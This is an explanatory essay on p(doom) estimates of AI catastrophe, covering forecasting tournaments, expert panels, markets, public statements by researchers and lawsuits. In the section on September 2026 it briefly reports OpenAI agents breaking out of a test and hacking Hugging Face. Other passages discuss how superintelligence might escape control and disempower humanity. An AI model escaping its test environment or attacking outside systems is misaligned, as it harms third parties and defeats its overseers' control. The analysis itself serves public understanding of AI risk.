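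An invented example with two forecasters shows why a better number is hard to produce. Ana puts the risk at 20%. She would move to 25% if an evaluator found dangerous abilities and to 10% if none were found. Ben puts it at 0.1% and would move to 0.5% or 0.06% in the same two cases. If the evaluator finds the abilities, the difference between their estimates grows from about 20 percentage points to 24.5, but the ratio of Ana's estimate to Ben's falls from 200 to 50. Whether the evidence has brought them closer together therefore depends on whether we measure the gap as a difference or a ratio.

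In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) searched more systematically for the observation that would change people's minds most. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, who produced 75 questions and arranged them in simplified networks, so that the answer to one changes the probability of the next. The networks resemble event trees, but the total probability at the end matters less than finding that observation.

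### A standing panel

Repeating forecasts is another way to learn from them. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who led the 2022 tournament, points out that economists have tracked expectations of inflation and growth since the 1960s. The Forecasting Research Institute now does something similar for AI. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year project, regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public.

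The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) doesn't estimate the risk of catastrophe, but it shows that forecasters' opinions about AI have changed. Panelists rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Over nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, whereas in 2022 the superforecasters expected AGI later than the experts did.

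The next survey, which closed on 10 June, did cover catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives a 2% chance that AI will kill more than 10% of humanity within some five-year period by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow. The figure is 10% if progress is rapid, meaning that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. An overall estimate would need a probability for each scenario. Without those, it could be anything from 2% to 10%, assuming that the risk in the panel's middle scenario falls between the two.

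Some of the difference between 2% and 10% may be due to regulation rather than speed. Weak regulation might make rapid progress more likely and also make AI more dangerous at any speed. Slowing AI down might therefore cut the risk by less than four-fifths. The forecasters did give a direct reason to expect speed itself to have some effect, saying that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt.

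The panel's scenario questions have also had problems. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey* objected that respondents had to choose between slow, moderate and rapid progress and could not reject all three. The institute later revised its first report because of a separate error involving a question whose answer would depend on other people's judgement.

### Smaller disasters

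The same survey asked about a much smaller event: AI causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both thought that if it happened at all, there was an even chance it would happen by 2035. That implies roughly a one-in-three chance by 2035, which is high enough for the result to be informative whether or not the event happens. The superforecasters gave a higher probability than the experts on this question, so they don't simply give low numbers to everything.

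Forecasts of smaller disasters can still vary a lot. Samotsvety (2024), a group of experienced forecasters, estimated the probability of possible precursors to an existential catastrophe. Three members put the probability of unintentional biological or chemical disasters at 10%, 2% and 0.8%. The group's way of averaging gave 2.6%, but an ordinary average would have given 4.3%.

The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a 2026 project involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, applies this idea to a wide range of disasters, with AI systems as the forecasters. Tim Harford, writing in the *Financial Times* in September 2026, describes forecasts for disasters ranging from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds to the loss of 10% of the world's population. The AI forecasters put the chance of the largest disaster at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050, and the chance of a catastrophe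 from any cause at 8.5% by 2050.

The table compares estimates of the chance that AI kills about a tenth of humanity or more.

| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI Risks Outlook, 2026 | under 0.5% | under 5% | – |

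The 2026 panel's figure for 2100, even assuming rapid progress, is slightly lower than the one the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022 without that assumption. AI has improved much faster than either group expected, so it would be odd if the risk had simply fallen. More likely, the figures differ because the two groups are made up of different people. Differences of opinion among people called experts seem to be at least as large as the effect of four years of news.

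Harford sees an advantage in forecasting smaller losses, since people can observe them and may learn something about larger ones. How much they can learn depends on how quickly disasters become rarer as they get bigger. There are six tenfold steps between a thousand deaths and a billion. If each step made a disaster half as likely, one in 64 disasters that killed at least a thousand people would kill at least a billion. If each step made it a fifth as likely, one in 15,625 would. It would take many disasters to tell these two patterns apart, and a takeover by a superintelligence might follow neither, since it might have no smaller version.

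Using AI forecasters adds its own uncertainty. They are very good at ordinary questions, and The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that two of them took the top places in a leading competition in September 2026. But Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published that November, describes several doubts about them. They did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Nobody yet knows how good they are at predicting events decades ahead. Like humans, they are also weak at forecasting progress in AI itself. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it solved one in September.

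Telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't help much either. According to researchers at the institute, the forecaster then raises all its AI-related estimates without really working out the consequences.

### Predicting the other forecasters

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), which Tetlock co-wrote, argues that tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback comes so slowly. It proposes testing people without relying on the outcome, by measuring how well they predict one another's judgements, including those about which questions are informative and which precautions would help.

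The main version is reciprocal scoring, in which each forecaster predicts what a group of other forecasters will say and earns more for getting closer. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the hope that if everyone expects everyone else to aim for the truth, they will all naturally settle on the most accurate answer.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested this on questions with checkable answers. They randomly assigned people to reciprocal scoring, to ordinary scoring against the outcome, or to a control group with neither. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the control group. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, calls the results very promising and adds that people took as much time and consulted as many sources under reciprocal scoring as under ordinary scoring.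 But it notes that the experiment was closer to a related method than to reciprocal scoring itself. The second study in the 2021 paper demonstrates how to run the method, but it can't establish whether the method works because it used a question whose answer nobody could check.

Suppose a forecaster has good private evidence that the risk is 10%, but expects the rest of the group to say 1%. Reciprocal scoring rewards her for predicting 1%. If the whole group shares a mistake, it rewards everyone for predicting that mistake. Participants in the 2022 tournament gave their own forecasts as well as predictions of other people's, so she could still have given 10% as her own forecast, but the reciprocal score would not have rewarded her for it.

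The tournament's scores for predicting other participants' forecasts are limited evidence about whose risk estimates are more accurate. In both groups, people with better scores gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth, the median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts, compared with 0.38% and 3% for the full groups. If skill at predicting other people's forecasts goes with skill at predicting the world, this is a reason to favour the lower figures. But the top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Hadshar also notes that the superforecasters scored better overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community who often discuss forecasts with each other, so they may have already known each other's opinions.

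*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, argues that none of these estimates comes from a validated method. Arvind Narayanan, one of its two authors, nevertheless advises the forecasting panel LEAP and considers it extremely valuable.

### Markets and interest rates

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens. If a contract costs 10 cents, traders are treating the event as roughly 10% likely, because anyone who thinks it more likely can expect to profit by buying.

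A contract that pays $1 if AI causes human extinction is worthless to its owner, because she will be dead when it pays. Its price should therefore be close to zero even if every trader is sure that extinction is coming. A contract that pays if humanity survives should trade as if survival were certain, because it pays in every future where money is useful. The long wait also distorts the price. At 4% interest, a guaranteed dollar in 2100 is worth only about 5 cents in 2026, so a survival contract could sell for 5 cents even if no trader were worried about extinction. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) proposes markets for events that nobody can verify, but such a market would still need some other standard for deciding who was right.

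A pessimist can make a different kind of bet by taking the money first. Suppose she borrows $100 now and promises to repay a larger sum in ten years if humanity still exists. If she thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction by then, she breaks even by promising about $111, ignoring ordinary interest, because she expects to repay only nine times out of ten. A lender can therefore calculate her p(doom) for that decade from the most she is willing to promise. The bet is only worth making if she spends the money before extinction, and the lender has to trust her to repay.

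Some economists have looked for the same effect in interest rates across the whole economy. In a standard model, the interest rate after inflation is roughly

r = ρ + h + γg,

where ρ is people's ordinary impatience, h is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth rate of their consumption and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. A higher chance of extinction makes saving less attractive, so lenders demand more. Rapid growth does the same, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save now. If investors expected AI to bring either extinction or an enormous boom within a few years, long-term interest rates should therefore be high. Low rates would suggest that investors expect neither.

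Interest rates are a reasonable test of the most dramatic predictions. If lenders wanted a 2% return in a safe world, a 10% chance of extinction in the next year would raise it to about 13%, which would be easy to notice. But most estimates of p(doom) cover much longer periods. A 10% risk over ten years adds only about one percentage point to the rate, and Ord's 10% over a century adds about a tenth of a point. Government borrowing, inflation policy and ageing populations can easily move rates by more than that. AI could also push rates down for a while if people who fear losing their jobs save more.

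A high interest rate would also be ambiguous, because it could mean that investors expect an economic boom. The market has no strong mechanism for correcting an underestimate of the danger. A trader who sees such an error can bet on rising interest rates by selling long-term bonds, but she profits only if other investors come to share her fear while she still has time to spend the money.

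## How did these numbers enter public debate, and how are they used there?

Most people who come across a p(doom) estimate find it in one person's interview or social media post, not in a survey or forecasting tournament. News reports and websites list these estimates side by side, often without including the question each person was answering. The first known use of the term, in a complaint about pessimists, came before such lists became common in 2023.

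### From a forum comment to the news

In May 2009 a commenter on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, wondered why p(doom) had "apparently been so consistently overestimated". People generally attribute the comment, the earliest known use of the term, to a programmer named Tim Tyler. He meant the end of the world from any cause, not specifically a catastrophe caused by AI. He suspected that some pessimists wanted attention, and noted that people had listened when the astronomer Martin Rees gave a probability of 0.5 in the book *Our Final Century*. L'Express, a Canadian newspaper, repeats the New York Times' account that a Boston programmer used the term first and Eliezer Yudkowsky later popularised it.

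AI researchers were giving such estimates before the term caught on. In 2011 an interviewer asked Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction. "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%," he answered, adding that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes this exchange and later ones.

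Android Authority, relying on the New York Times, writes that p(doom) began as a tongue-in-cheek way to express how worried someone was. The term reached a wide audience in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn the public. Business Insider described it as a score out of 100 for the chance of AI "destroying humanity" and said a high score marked someone as a "doomer". That description leaves out permanent loss of control, which many researchers included in their estimates.

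### Figures from prominent people

The table gives some of the best-known figures with whatever the speaker specified.

| Speaker | Figure | Outcome | Time horizon or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, 2024 | below 0.01% | AI wipes out humanity | none stated |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | above 10% | AI kills all humans | within the next decade |
| Yoshua Bengio, 2023 | about 20% | "it turns out catastrophic" | none stated |
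| Victoria Krakovna, 2023 | about 20% | her own death from AI | before 2100 |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none stated |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2024 | above 50% | "the existential threat" | none stated |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2026 | 10–20% | p(doom), not defined | none stated |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, undated | above 95% | human extinction | if anyone builds superintelligence |
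| Roman Yampolskiy, undated | 99.99% | p(doom), not defined | none stated |

In 2024 Hinton distinguished between his own impression, which was above 50%, and the 10–20% he arrived at after allowing for other people's opinions, so the lower figure doesn't mean that he became more hopeful. The book's website accurately quotes the higher figure, and Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, accurately reports the lower one, which Hinton repeated on CNN in August 2026. He also told CNN that anybody who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

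Amodei, who heads Anthropic, paired his 25% with a 75% chance that AI's future goes well, so the 25% has to cover nearly everything that could go badly wrong. Lists often give his estimate as 10–25%, a range that includes people misusing AI, institutions failing to cope, and AI escaping control. Hubinger, who works for him, estimated only the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years. One person could easily hold both estimates. Someone who thinks there is a 25% chance of things going very badly, and that two in five of those futures end in extinction within a decade, puts the chance of extinction by then at 10%.

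An interviewer asked Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, for the probability that she herself would die from AI before 2100, and she answered 20%. That could be higher or lower than her p(doom), because she could die in an AI disaster that humanity survives, or die of something else before an existential catastrophe.

LeCun, who used to lead AI research at Meta, has mostly compared the risk from AI with other risks. In lists that give his estimate as "below 0.01%", the explanation is that AI is less likely to wipe us out than an asteroid. But if the risk of extinction from an asteroid is about one in a billion per year, it is about one in ten million per century, a thousand times smaller than 0.01%. Scribner reports that LeCun more recently called any guess a wild one but said that doom was "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". That is a much weaker claim, because someone who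 puts the chance of nuclear holocaust at 10% could agree with it and still have a p(doom) of 1%.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reconstructs an argument by the computer scientist Yampolskiy from a podcast interview. He compares controlling superintelligence forever to building a perpetual motion machine, because the software would have to stay free of errors for a hundred years or more while it kept changing itself. Over a period that long, even a moderate yearly risk accumulates to an extreme total. A 5% chance of catastrophe every year would come to 40% over ten years and 99.99% over 180.

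Yudkowsky's 95% estimate is conditional on someone building superintelligence, as the title of his book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, indicates. Someone who agreed with that estimate but thought there was only a 40% chance of anyone building superintelligence would have an overall p(doom) of 38%. Hinton has attributed a figure of "99.999" percent to Yudkowsky, but the book's website corrects this and calls it an insane degree of confidence.

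### September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes his thread at length. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He did not give a percentage, and "could" is compatible with almost any probability above zero.

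Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly agreed. In a post reproduced in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, he wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and that he thought the chance "is >10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. In a follow-up, he called the risk from present models low and said he was worried about superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves.

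A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, then wrote that AI could cause extinction or something similarly bad "in the next few years", and that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. Anthropic declined to comment on the posts, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*.

By Wednesday, Coxon's thread had over 110 million views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic among people who had just learned that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of extinction. Some reports treated the figure more lightly. Tom's Hardware joked in the subheading of *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* that the risk was slightly lower than the New York Jets' chance of reaching the playoffs.

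Within days, several outlets had combined Coxon's deadline with Hubinger's percentage. Chen's headline, *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (2026), attributes Hubinger's figure to Coxon and changes the date, though the article itself credits Hubinger correctly. L'Express also credits Coxon with the 10% but keeps the ten-year period. The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) has "within the decade" in its subheading and "within the next decade" in its first paragraph. Shendruk's critical commentary, *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), quotes Hubinger's post accurately but soon afterwards restates it as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030".

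The changed date makes the estimate much more alarming. If the risk is the same every year, a 10% risk over ten years means about a 4.4% risk by the end of 2030. A 10% risk by the end of 2030 would grow to about 22% over the full ten years. Hubinger may well expect the risk to vary from year to year, since he is worried about systems that don't exist yet, but he doesn't give a figure for 2030 in his post.

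Coxon later told CNN that there was no risk of extinction "right now" because current models weren't intelligent enough to outsmart humanity, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. But he told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. Losing control is a different outcome from extinction and could come years earlier.

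Politicians also reacted. The AZB's *Anthropic Safety Researcher Warns AI Could Pose Existential Risk* reports that Darren Jones, a former British minister, wrote to the prime minister asking for an international treaty on AI. In Washington, Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already proposed a ban on superintelligence, called senators to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX said in October that they supported slowing AI development across the industry.

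Hubinger's percentage deserves little of the credit for this. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and hacked another company, Hugging Face, and more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking the American government to support efforts to pace AI development. Harford, writing two weeks later, could not explain why Hubinger's post had provoked such a strong reaction, but suggested its timing, soon after the hack, or its cheerful exclamation mark.

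### Describing a view and picking a side

People often use a p(doom) to say roughly how worried they are. When an interviewer gave his own figure as between 10% and 90%, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher now at Anthropic, replied that he would probably give the same range. That range is far too wide to bet on, but it still expresses an opinion because it rejects both confident pessimism and confident optimism. Axios similarly notes that 10% can be shorthand within an AI company for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, while other people hear a safety warning. They would not board a plane if the manufacturer's head of safety gave it a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe.

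A figure can also show which side someone is on. In 2023 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance of doom at 70% and called people "very unreasonable" if they put it below about 20%. Listeners may learn more from this about which opinions he considers acceptable than about how he reached 70%. The book's website criticizes people in Silicon Valley for trading these numbers "a bit like baseball cards". Harford compares much forecasting to small talk, and asks whether exchanging p(doom) estimates helps people start serious conversations about AI or avoid them.

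The book's website nevertheless collects eleven experts' comments, many with figures, and uses them to argue that even a 5% chance of killing everyone would be far more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field of AI immediately. This argument is effective because it relies on a figure that many moderately worried researchers would give, rather than on Yudkowsky's 95%. But readers also have to accept that a shutdown would work and would not cause comparable harm, and the 5% figure doesn't support either claim.

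Some campaigns give no estimate. In 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included people with very different estimates, such as Legg, who had put the risk at 5% to 50%, and the researcher Dan Hendrycks, whose p(doom) was above 80%. Max Tegmark, by contrast, gave his own estimate of 90% while asking companies to calculate the risk themselves.

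People also disagree about how a high p(doom) affects those who hear it. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but argued that the higher it gets, the more likely humanity is to rally against it. The book's website warns that a high p(doom) could instead discourage people from acting. Some people have a high p(doom) because they think the world can't prevent catastrophe, and others because they think it can but won't. If everyone assumes the first reason, they may give up on preventing a preventable disaster. The website suggests giving several probabilities instead, each assuming a different response from society. An estimate such as "80% if we carry on, 10% if we stop" would make it clear that the speaker thinks society can greatly reduce the risk.

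### Evidence in court

In 2023, anonymous plaintiffs brought a proposed class action against OpenAI in a federal court in California, mainly over its use of personal data. Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices* quotes their claim that AI companies were putting society on a plane that over half of surveyed experts thought had "at least a 10% chance of crashing and killing everyone on board". In the 2022 survey of AI researchers, 48% gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, with human extinction given as an example. If the plaintiffs meant that survey question, they changed 48% to over half and treated every extremely bad outcome as the death of everyone. They also asked the court to freeze commercial access to OpenAI's products until the company had introduced safeguards.

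On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop them from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best current models. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses the companies of assigning "terrifying and intolerably high odds" to devastating outcomes, including the death of every person on Earth. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* lists Amodei's 25% estimate among the remarks the plaintiffs cite.

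The plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair business practices. Their lawyer, Matthew Platkin, told Common Dreams that it was illegal for companies to develop and release products "they know are unsafe in any respect" (*Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech's Advanced, Unregulated, and 'Insane' AI*). For this argument, it matters less whether Amodei's figure is accurate than whether he believed it. Although a subjective probability is weak evidence about the future, it is fairly good evidence of what the speaker thought at the time.

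Amodei's 25% figure can't support the whole case, however. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, an Associated Press story, reports that the plaintiffs also rely on documented cyberattacks by AI systems. Reading the 25% as the chance of everyone dying would also overstate what Amodei said.

The case may discourage executives from giving figures. Shendruk's list gives the p(doom) of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as "above 0%", which would be of little use to a plaintiff. But avoiding percentages offers little protection, since both lawsuits quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world".

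Other plaintiffs have asked for limits on AI development because of harm to users. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* describes a suit in which Florida accuses OpenAI of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and harming children. The state has asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states allege that ChatGPT coached people to harm themselves or others, and want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can align them with human values.

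### Is the number a form of advertising?

Many people suspected that Hubinger's post was marketing. Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, and saying that a product might outwit humanity makes it sound powerful. The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of the messages could be "PR and marketing". Shendruk argues that a p(doom) rests on the speaker's reputation rather than on data, a criticism that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made in more detail. Shendruk thinks such figures also benefit companies by distracting people from present harms, such as fraud with faked videos, and cites a database of more than 1,600 AI incidents.

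The timing supports the marketing explanation more than the researchers' own writing does. Hubinger told potential investors that his company had no plan for its most important safety problem, and Coxon gave up his job. Two months later, the nonprofits went to court and cited similar warnings from company leaders. Marketing also doesn't explain the highest figures well, since Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy don't sell AI systems, though Yudkowsky does sell a book about the danger.

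Coxon accused executives and senior researchers of the opposite, playing down their fears in public "to sound sensible". Outsiders can't easily check this, but an anonymous survey of employees at the leading companies could let them compare employees' private estimates with what their leaders say. The results wouldn't settle how high the risk is, because leaders can exaggerate a real danger or sincerely warn of an imaginary one.

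### What researchers have learned about the debate

A p(doom) doesn't show why people disagree. Koçak and colleagues (December 2025, revised September 2026) looked for the reasons in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast. They used language models to break guests' arguments about AI into five kinds of premises: present facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and values. Two models worked separately on each argument, and a third combined their answers. Two human reviewers checked the results for 200 arguments and had no reservations about 196.

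Speakers on the podcast reached 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. The researchers paired each optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, and found that the two contradicted each other in 82% of pairs. They then looked for the root of each disagreement, a difference that would remain even if the two sides settled the others. The last column of the table shows how often each kind of premise would be the root if people disagreed about each kind in proportion to how often they used it.

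| What the two sides disagree about | Share of root disagreements | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable and largely agree about what AI can do now. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and thinks that many good AI systems could restrain a bad one. Yampolskiy expects AI systems to modify themselves and thinks there would be no second chance after a failure. Their percentages are at opposite ends of the range mostly because of these two differences, and research could make progress on both.

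Definitions account for only about 4% of the root disagreements, which seems odd given how many things people mean by "doom". This may be partly because guests in a long interview have time to describe the outcome they fear. The method may also miss some confusion, because it counts a disagreement only when two people make incompatible claims about the same thing, and people who use "doom" for different events may not be contradicting each other. The sample includes only people whom one host chose to interview, and the results describe the reasons they gave, which may not be why they hold their views.

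Two people who give the same low estimate can also have very different expectations. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three groups. One group expects superintelligence to escape control and destroy or permanently disempower humanity. Another thinks that its makers will control it and that whoever builds it first will be able to dominate everyone else. The last expects AI to take over much human work without becoming powerful enough for either outcome. People in the second and third groups could both put the risk of AI wiping out humanity at 1%. But someone in the second might want their country to win a race for superintelligence, while someone in the third might be more concerned about unemployment.

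It is unclear whether any experiment has isolated the effect of stating a number. Field's readers hardly changed their minds after reading warnings about technology, and the audience at Harvard became more worried after a talk, but neither study compared the same warning with and without a percentage. The lightning experiment varied a survey question rather than a warning. The events of September 2026 don't settle the matter either, since Hubinger's post, which gave a percentage, had more than 10 million views by the BBC's count, while Coxon's thread, which gave none, had about ten times as many by Axios' count.

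Researchers could test the number's effect directly and at low cost by randomly assigning people to read a version of Hubinger's post that gives the risk as "more than 10%", "more than 1%" or "a serious chance". They could then ask readers for their own estimates and which policies they support, and repeat the questions a month later. Since every version would come from the same Anthropic researcher and warn of the same outcome, any difference between the groups would be due to the number.

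## Can a single figure be justified when nothing like it has happened before?

In 2024, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that governments should not base policy on probability estimates of existential risk from AI. They reissued the essay in October 2026, the month after Hubinger's 10% estimate spread, because they thought the newer estimates were no more rigorous than the old ones. They argue that nobody has given a sceptic a good reason to accept any particular figure for AI, though they don't claim that the probability of a unique event is meaningless.

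### The case against the number

People would ask for evidence before acting on a claim that aliens had an 80% chance of landing within ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can offer a sceptic only three kinds of support for a probability: past cases, a theory from which it follows, or personal judgement. They hold that human extinction from AI has no reference class (a set of similar past events to count), that no theory of it is good enough to yield a probability, and that no track record can show skill at forecasting it.

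They also argue that a government owes people an explanation when it limits their freedom, and that it shouldn't act on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who publishes odds for the Kentucky Derby has no such duty. Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models openly. Many people and companies benefit from open models, so a government would have to tell them why they should give these up, and an expert's unexplained 10% is not a reason they can examine.

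Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasts of AI risk as academic work, or to their use by companies and other private decision-makers. They welcome forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, and the preface to the *AI as Normal Technology* reissue says that forecasters don't intend to mislead anyone. In a follow-up essay, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026), they also accept calculations of expected harm for pandemics. A 2019 report by a board convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and put the cost of adequate preparation at $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should have listened. Their argument therefore depends on AI extinction being much harder to estimate than a pandemic.

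### Past cases

Car insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and their estimate might vary by 20% depending on the data they choose. Political events are harder to estimate. Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro would have been unprecedented, but that forecasters could still compare it with failed negotiations or with countries leaving international agreements. For AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

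They concede that this is a matter of degree, since no event has a single correct reference class. Scott Alexander starts from a similar point in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He argues that most technologies don't destroy the world, which is a reason to begin with a low figure, but that AI is more likely to destroy it than a new way of cracking walnuts, so counting technologies can't give the whole answer.

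A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of past cases matters. One analyst lists 1,000 major inventions, none of which ended humanity. A standard rule for events that have never happened in n trials, 1/(n + 2), gives a risk of about 0.1%. Another analyst lists 20 occasions when a much more capable species moved in among less capable ones, finds that the weaker species died out in five, and estimates the risk at 25%. The two estimates differ by a factor of 250, although both analysts counted correctly.

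Analysts can estimate some dangers by extrapolating from small events to large ones. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, explains why this fails for AI. There have been too few deaths from AI to establish a trend, and any trend would describe today's systems rather than the future ones people fear. Experience of the wrong cases can also make people overconfident. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, recalls that Admiral William Leahy, speaking "as an expert in explosives", told President Truman the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy's mistake supports the sceptics' view that old cases are a poor guide to new technology, but it doesn't support a low estimate.

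### A theory of the event

In a Sherlock Holmes story, the detective puts the chance of catching a thief at exactly two-thirds. He can do so because he has worked out that the thief is smashing six busts of Napoleon to find a jewel, and the only uncertainty left is which bust contains it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept one estimate of this kind for human extinction, the risk from asteroids. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help researchers calculate how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide.

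Nothing comparable exists for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a brain, but we can't tell from such an estimate whether people could control it. Carlsmith's six steps are a partial theory, since he sets out what would have to happen, but he still relies on judgement to give each step a probability.

A better reply is that people can forecast without a theory. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a response to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, describes the site's question on whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The combined forecast was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. In the same weeks, one magazine wrote that Moscow "probably won't move on Ukraine", President Biden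 called an invasion a "distinct possibility", and a headline on 9 February said it would not happen. The forecasters had no equations to predict what the Russian government would do, but they could learn from many earlier wars and watch the troops. A single success is also limited evidence.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that no model can estimate the chance that the model itself is wrong, so a careful forecaster always ends up guessing. That is true, but it also applies to physics. When Ord and colleagues allowed for errors in the collider safety argument, nearly all of their corrected risk estimate came from their guesses about those errors. The result was still useful because it showed that the published bound expressed too much confidence, though it didn't measure the risk.

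### Judgement and track records

Forecasters' judgements of AI risk differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at between 0.25% and 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and judged them to be speculation that anyone might offer. Participants who were more accurate on the short-range questions did not favour any particular long-range figure.

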